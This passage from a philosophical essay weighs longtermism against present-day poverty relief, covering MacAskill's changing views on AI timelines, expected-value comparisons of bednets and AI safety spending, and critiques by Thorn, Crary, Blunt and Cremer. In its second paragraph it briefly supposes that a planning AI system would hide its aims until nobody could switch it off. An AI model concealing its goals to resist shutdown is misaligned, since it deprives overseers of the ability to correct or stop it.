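MacAskill chose the book's emphasis partly with its audience in mind. In forum comments that Lifland quotes, he said that AI risk was a large enough question to need its own book. He also said that AI risk had done poorly when researchers tested messages on the educated public, and that many people hated it as a "tech bro issue". In the same comment he said that most people working on existential risk, himself included, thought the large majority of the risk came from AI. Lifland worried that readers who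 joined the movement because of the book would feel misled when they discovered this, and guessed that about a quarter would. MacAskill thanked him for "constructive critical engagement" but said he was too busy to reply in full.

Lifland and Thorn therefore want the book to say more about AI for different reasons. Lifland thinks an AI takeover is quite likely, while Thorn has suggested that people could simply switch a dangerous system off. A longer discussion might have answered her by explaining that a system capable of planning would have a reason to hide its aims until nobody could switch it off.

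MacAskill has since moved closer to Lifland's view of when human-level AI might arrive. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, "I've really changed my view on AI timelines", and said he took seriously the possibility that it would arrive within three to five years. He now works on preparing for a period in which AI might produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. He had doubted that we live at the hinge of history because any particular period is unlikely to be the crucial one. He changed his mind partly because people who reasoned in detail about the causes of change had made better predictions about COVID-19, solar power and AI than people who expected broad trends to continue.

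His estimate of the danger has changed much less. He told Mounk that AI was the most serious risk facing humanity, ahead of pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. But he put the chance of losing control of it, with mass violence or harm to humans, at between 1% and 10%. That range includes the book's 3%, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

MacAskill still thinks an AI takeover would differ from ordinary extinction. In a later forum comment, he wrote that AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future", because AI would probably spread to the stars even if humans lost power. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against making reducing existential risk the overwhelming priority. They think people can also shape the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent.

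His recent work also covers what rich people should do with their money. In an October 2026 Forethought podcast, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss paying for AI labour for good causes while AI is advancing very fast, and why wealthy donors should consider letting others decide where much of their money goes.

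## Whether concern for the far future excuses neglect of present injustice

If the future could hold trillions of people, almost any wrong done to people now can look small. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary accuses longtermists of letting the number of prospective people "drown out current moral problems". If she is right, longtermism is worse than an oversight, because it lets comfortable people feel justified in ignoring injustice. Thorn objects mainly to who makes such judgements, and her objection also applies to charity for people alive today.

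### Two hundred lives against a thousand

Suppose a donor has enough money to save 200 people now. The same money spent on preventing extinction would lower the risk by one in a billion. If a trillion future lives are at stake, the expected gain is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1,000 lives,

or five times as many. A donor who cares only about the expected number of lives will therefore let the 200 die, for one chance in a billion of making any difference.

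This result depends on counting people who never exist as lives lost. Without that assumption, the gain falls to eight lives, a billionth of the eight billion people now alive, and saving the 200 does 25 times as much good. The calculation also leaves out any good the 200 might do for later generations. Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, thinks helping people out of poverty is as likely to improve the long run as almost anything else we could do.

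Another assumption is that tiny benefits to a vast number of people add up. Each of the trillion people gains at most an extra one-in-a-billion chance of a life, while each of the 200 escapes death. Some moral theories don't let small claims outweigh large ones, however many people have them. In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) uses such theories to challenge the claim that strong longtermism fits a wide range of ethical outlooks.

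Greaves and MacAskill reply in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet may have had a duty to fight. They admit in a note that this Briton wasn't giving up a chance to save many identified people. A donor who decides against bednets isn't giving up such a chance either, because nobody can tell which children the nets would have saved. But the difference matters if the 200 are already in hospital, because then they can be identified.

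The answer also depends on the probability that the money prevents a catastrophe, as the figures in Greaves and MacAskill's paper show. They assume that bednets save a life for about $4,000, so saving 200 people costs $800,000. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted work on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. At that rate, $800,000 would lower it by eight in a billion, which would save an expected 8,000 lives if a trillion are at stake. They also estimate that $250 billion spent on healthcare systems would remove 1% of a one-in-22,000 risk of human extinction from a pandemic. At that rate, $800,000 would save an expected one and a half lives. So if a trillion lives are at stake, spending the $800,000 on AI safety would save forty times as many lives in expectation as spending it on bednets, but spending it on healthcare systems would save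 less than a hundredth as many.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence about AI safety work, the option that comes out best in their estimates. They would also reject an estimate of a trillion future beings as far too low. Their main estimate is an expected 10<sup>24</sup>, which makes even the pandemic spending look excellent, but it relies on the possibility that we settle space or create conscious machines. They have some sympathy with the objection that they are doing little more than asserting their own probabilities, though they think that probabilities low enough to defeat their argument would be unreasonable.

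Showing that an option does more good does not by itself show that the donor ought to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill hold that when the stakes are very high, we ought to choose an option close to the best if it breaks no serious moral constraint and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They deny that this would have justified the guillotine, even if the French Revolution made the world more liberal in the long run. They argue that some constraints are close to absolute, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

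Now suppose the 200 people are ill because the donor's factory poisoned their water. He owes them treatment, and rescuing other people, however many, doesn't change that. Greaves and MacAskill's argument might excuse him for not helping people he hasn't harmed, but it doesn't imply that he can help others instead of treating these 200, since a duty to repair harm one has caused is plausibly a serious constraint.

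How far this protects longtermism from its critics depends on how much of today's poverty results from wrongs by rich people and countries. According to one viewer's summary of her video, Thorn compares effective altruism to nineteenth-century philanthropy, in which the rich gave money away to avoid criticism of how they had made it. Someone whose fortune comes from exploitation should work out whom to repay before considering how to do the most good.

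### How much the future should get

Under strong longtermism, the donor should fund the future if the estimates are right. In her 2019 talk, Greaves explored the claim that someone who ignored the next hundred or even thousand years would often still rank actions fairly accurately. She was discussing an "open-minded philanthropist" with billions to spend on any cause, and she didn't mean that the next thousand years are unimportant. But if the philanthropist follows the ranking, the 200 still go without help.

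Weaker longtermism does not determine what the donor should do. If the long-term future is one key priority among several, the donor can save the 200 and still think that society should spend more on preventing pandemics. Spending 1% of society's resources on the long-term future, which would satisfy MacAskill for now, hardly amounts to abandoning the poor, though it would harm people in need if the 1% came from foreign aid rather than from spending on luxury cars.

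Plant complains that "key priority" is undefined, which leaves readers to guess how much should go to the future and how much to global poverty. He also doubts that accepting longtermism would change much, because we already have reason to worry about pandemics, wars and AI. This doubt is a problem for Crary as well as for MacAskill. If longtermists and others would support much the same work, longtermism can't be diverting much from the present.

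A member of the Effective Altruism Forum published a long reply to Plant. The writer conceded that MacAskill may have been too vague about how much the future should get, and suspected he had done this deliberately. In the writer's view, everyone would ideally learn longtermism at school and choose a career by its principles. The writer argued that such a society wouldn't let people die in the street, because that would make it unstable and because it would want as many people as possible to work productively for the future.

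This is meant to reassure, but it makes help for the poor depend on how useful they are to people who don't exist yet. Crary cites Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis as an example of where such reasoning can lead. Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that their lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally give priority to the worse off. Crary replies that Beckstead hasn't disavowed the reasoning.

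Other longtermists make weaker claims. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best longtermist work. An argument for spending the next billion dollars on the future doesn't by itself justify spending the next trillion. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

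The conflict with the present may also be smaller than it appears in the invented case, since preventing extinction protects people who are already alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, the donor's $800,000 would save 64 living people in expectation, which is still fewer than 200. But those figures are based on only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century. If the chance is 3%, as MacAskill estimates for an AI takeover, and a billion dollars still averts 1% of that risk, the donation would save about 1,900.

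That calculation assumes that the catastrophe comes soon and kills everyone, and it relies on an unverified estimate of what a billion dollars can do. Even so, it shows that someone who cared only about people now alive could prefer AI safety to bednets. The argument would then be about the size of a present danger and have little to do with the far future.

### What nobody can measure

In the last part of her video, Thorn criticises effective altruists for what sounds like the opposite fault. *Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube’s “The Rich Have Their Own Ethics”* quotes her as saying that they tend to prefer "short-term, small-scale interventions" that don't address root causes. One cause is measurability bias, which means favouring interventions because their effects are easy to measure, not because they do the most good. A trial can show how many children survive because of bednets, but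 it can't show in advance what a campaign for land reform will achieve, so people who insist on measured results will tend to pass over the campaign. Thorn acknowledges that some effective altruists, including Singer, discuss the problem, but she thinks none of the movement's philosophers she has read quite understands how deep the problem is.

Thorn's example is MrBeast, a YouTube star who paid for a thousand blind people to have their sight restored. According to the viewer who summarised the video, she argues that neither MrBeast nor an effective altruist who might celebrate his generosity asks how to change the world. A health service that paid for the operations would have made his generosity unnecessary. In a comment under the video, a disabled viewer went further, arguing that disabled people suffer because the world routinely fails to accommodate them, and that starting with their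 disabilities "puts the cart before the horse".

Thorn also argues that "business clout" decides when what is measurable differs from what would do the most good, and that this is why Westerners lead so many of the movement's top-rated charities. This is plausible, since founders who know how to run trials and talk to donors have an advantage over a local group that doesn't, even if the local group does more good. But the claim needs evidence, such as an example of a good local group that the evaluators overlooked.

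Some of her evidence is weak. She quotes Anthony Kalulu, a Ugandan farmer and critic of the movement, who says there is "no chance" that someone in abject poverty would credit its charities with helping them more than traditional aid agencies do. Forum members replied that these charities have small budgets, so few poor people will have come across one. Another member pointed to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty.

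A more serious objection is that funding systemic change also lets people die, because the money can't then pay for medicine. One commenter complained that Thorn says nothing about this. Suppose our donor spends the $800,000 on a campaign with one chance in a hundred of winning a reform that saves 50,000 people. The expected gain is 500 lives, but 99 times in a hundred the campaign fails and saves no one, and the 200 die. Someone who makes this choice can't object in principle to giving up lives they could certainly save now for a chance of saving more later. Their choice differs from the longtermist's bet only in degree, though a chance of one in a hundred is ten million times better than one in a billion.

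Effective altruists already fund some systemic change. *Some Reflections* mentions the Lead Exposure Elimination Project and the RESET Alcohol Initiative, both of which work on government policy. A legal limit on lead in paint removes a cause of poisoning rather than only helping the victims. But it doesn't redistribute wealth or power, so it won't satisfy a critic who wants to change the economic system.

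### One complaint or two

It seems odd to accuse the same people of caring too much about short-term results and of sacrificing the present to a future that nobody can measure. *Some Reflections* gives two figures for 2019 that each counter only one of these charges. Around 70% of the movement's funding went to near-term work, which is good evidence against neglect of the present. Only 28–32% of its most engaged members were clearly working on short-term, easily measured projects, which is some evidence against measurability bias. Both figures predate MacAskill's book and the FTX money.

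Thorn comes close to making a single complaint that covers both faults when she says that MacAskill and Ord write a lot about progress and humanity's potential, but "almost nothing about who gets to define those concepts", who counts as an expert or whose vision of the future gets heard. Someone has to decide how to compare a life saved with a gain in political freedom in global health, or that a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion in longtermism. No measurement settles either question, so the answer depends on whose judgement people trust.

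The problem is worse for longtermism because trials limit what anyone can plausibly claim about bednets, while nothing comparable limits estimates of the danger from AI, which MacAskill puts at 3% and Lifland at 35%.

Longtermism also shows that effective altruists will fund work whose results they can't measure. They could therefore have turned to land reform, but they put AI and pandemics first. They had longtermist reasons to consider institutions too. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the usual arguments for longtermism may hold up better for institutions than for individuals. Effective altruists may be right that extinction matters more, but a bias towards measurable results can't explain their choice, so prestige may have influenced it, as Thorn suspects.

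### Crary's harsher charge

Crary argues that better estimates wouldn't help. She thinks we have to know the history of the institutions that keep racism going to understand what is wrong with it, and that people who measure wellbeing from an impartial, universal standpoint can't see this. Some effective altruists have replied that they can evaluate social movements with the methods of sociology, but Crary answers that their standpoint prevents them from doing so.

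This seems too strong, since MacAskill pays much attention to the history of the campaign against slavery. Crary's criticism of his practical advice is more convincing. MacAskill writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but then advises readers to donate to effective non-profits, so she calls his talk of systemic change "empty rhetoric". He also calls the damage that warming could do to poor tropical countries a "colossal injustice". Crary objects that he treats it as something that may happen later and sets aside how to respond, although climate change is already killing people and driving them from their homes.

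Her harshest claim is that longtermist reasoning makes preventing extinction seem important enough to justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions. She credits Émile Torres, one of longtermism's most vocal critics, with drawing attention to this. Crary accepts that some longtermists oppose such measures, but finds "frighteningly few safeguards" in their theories. Greaves and MacAskill provide one in the constraints that rule out the guillotine, though they discuss it only in a note. Thorn seems to distance herself from Torres. One viewer counted at least two places in the video where she presents Torres as unfair or as taking criticism too far.

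In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) extends this criticism to technology companies. She argues that longtermists treat building human-level AI as a philanthropic project of the highest importance, which encourages people to play down the harm AI companies do now through biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use. She is right that projections of enormous future wellbeing don't excuse these harms.

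Crary's account of longtermists' role is less persuasive. Greaves and MacAskill discuss advanced AI mainly as a danger, and Crary herself mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early influence on the movement, wants the United States to halt AI research. People who warn that AI may kill everyone are unlikely allies for the companies building it, although they do help a company if they add that someone will build it anyway and that the builder should be someone careful.

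### Who decides

Blunt's main worry in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power* is unaccountable power. He imagines a decent, generous billionaire who offers you a much better life if you become his slave, and promises never to use his power against you. Blunt would refuse, because a right that depends on someone else's goodwill is only a privilege. He thinks effective altruists are too comfortable with such power. He also thinks existential risk makes the danger worse, because it resembles the "supreme emergency" that dictators use to justify suspending law and democracy.

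The comparison with slavery is unfair to most philanthropy, because a donor who pays for vaccine research doesn't own anybody. It fits better when a few people make a choice that nobody can later reverse, such as which values to build into a very powerful AI. Blunt's objection doesn't depend on longtermism, since he also applies it to the Gates Foundation, which spends roughly $5 billion a year, much of it on the health and education of people alive today.

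Thorn makes a similar point about the movement itself, drawing on one of its internal critics, Carla Zoe Cremer. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing approaches to studying existential risk were not yet adequate and might even increase harm. They wanted researchers to accommodate a range of values and to account for the dangers of exceptional measures against a catastrophe. Cremer also urged the movement to protect whistleblowers, make its funding decisions transparent and give ordinary members some control over them. Blunt supports such reforms. One reply on the forum was that the money belongs to the donors, not the community. That is legally correct, but it leaves the final decisions to a few rich people.

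Ord and MacAskill do discuss who should decide humanity's future. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, would deliberate about what future to aim for. MacAskill thinks anything like this is unlikely to happen, but treats it as "an ideal to try to approximate". *Some Reflections* gives this as part of its answer to Thorn, and adds that most longtermists are trying to make sure there is a future for anyone to shape, a goal that people with very different visions can work on together. The poster agrees with Thorn that a small elite should not have so much influence, and would have liked MacAskill's book to include a chapter on the problem.

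The poster also wonders whether work on existential risk might rest on unstated moral assumptions. It must make some moral assumptions, because anyone who puts a possible pandemic ahead of present hunger has already judged what matters most. Ord's proposal would give everyone a say once humanity was safe, but the donor in the invented case has to choose before then, without the 200 people having a say.
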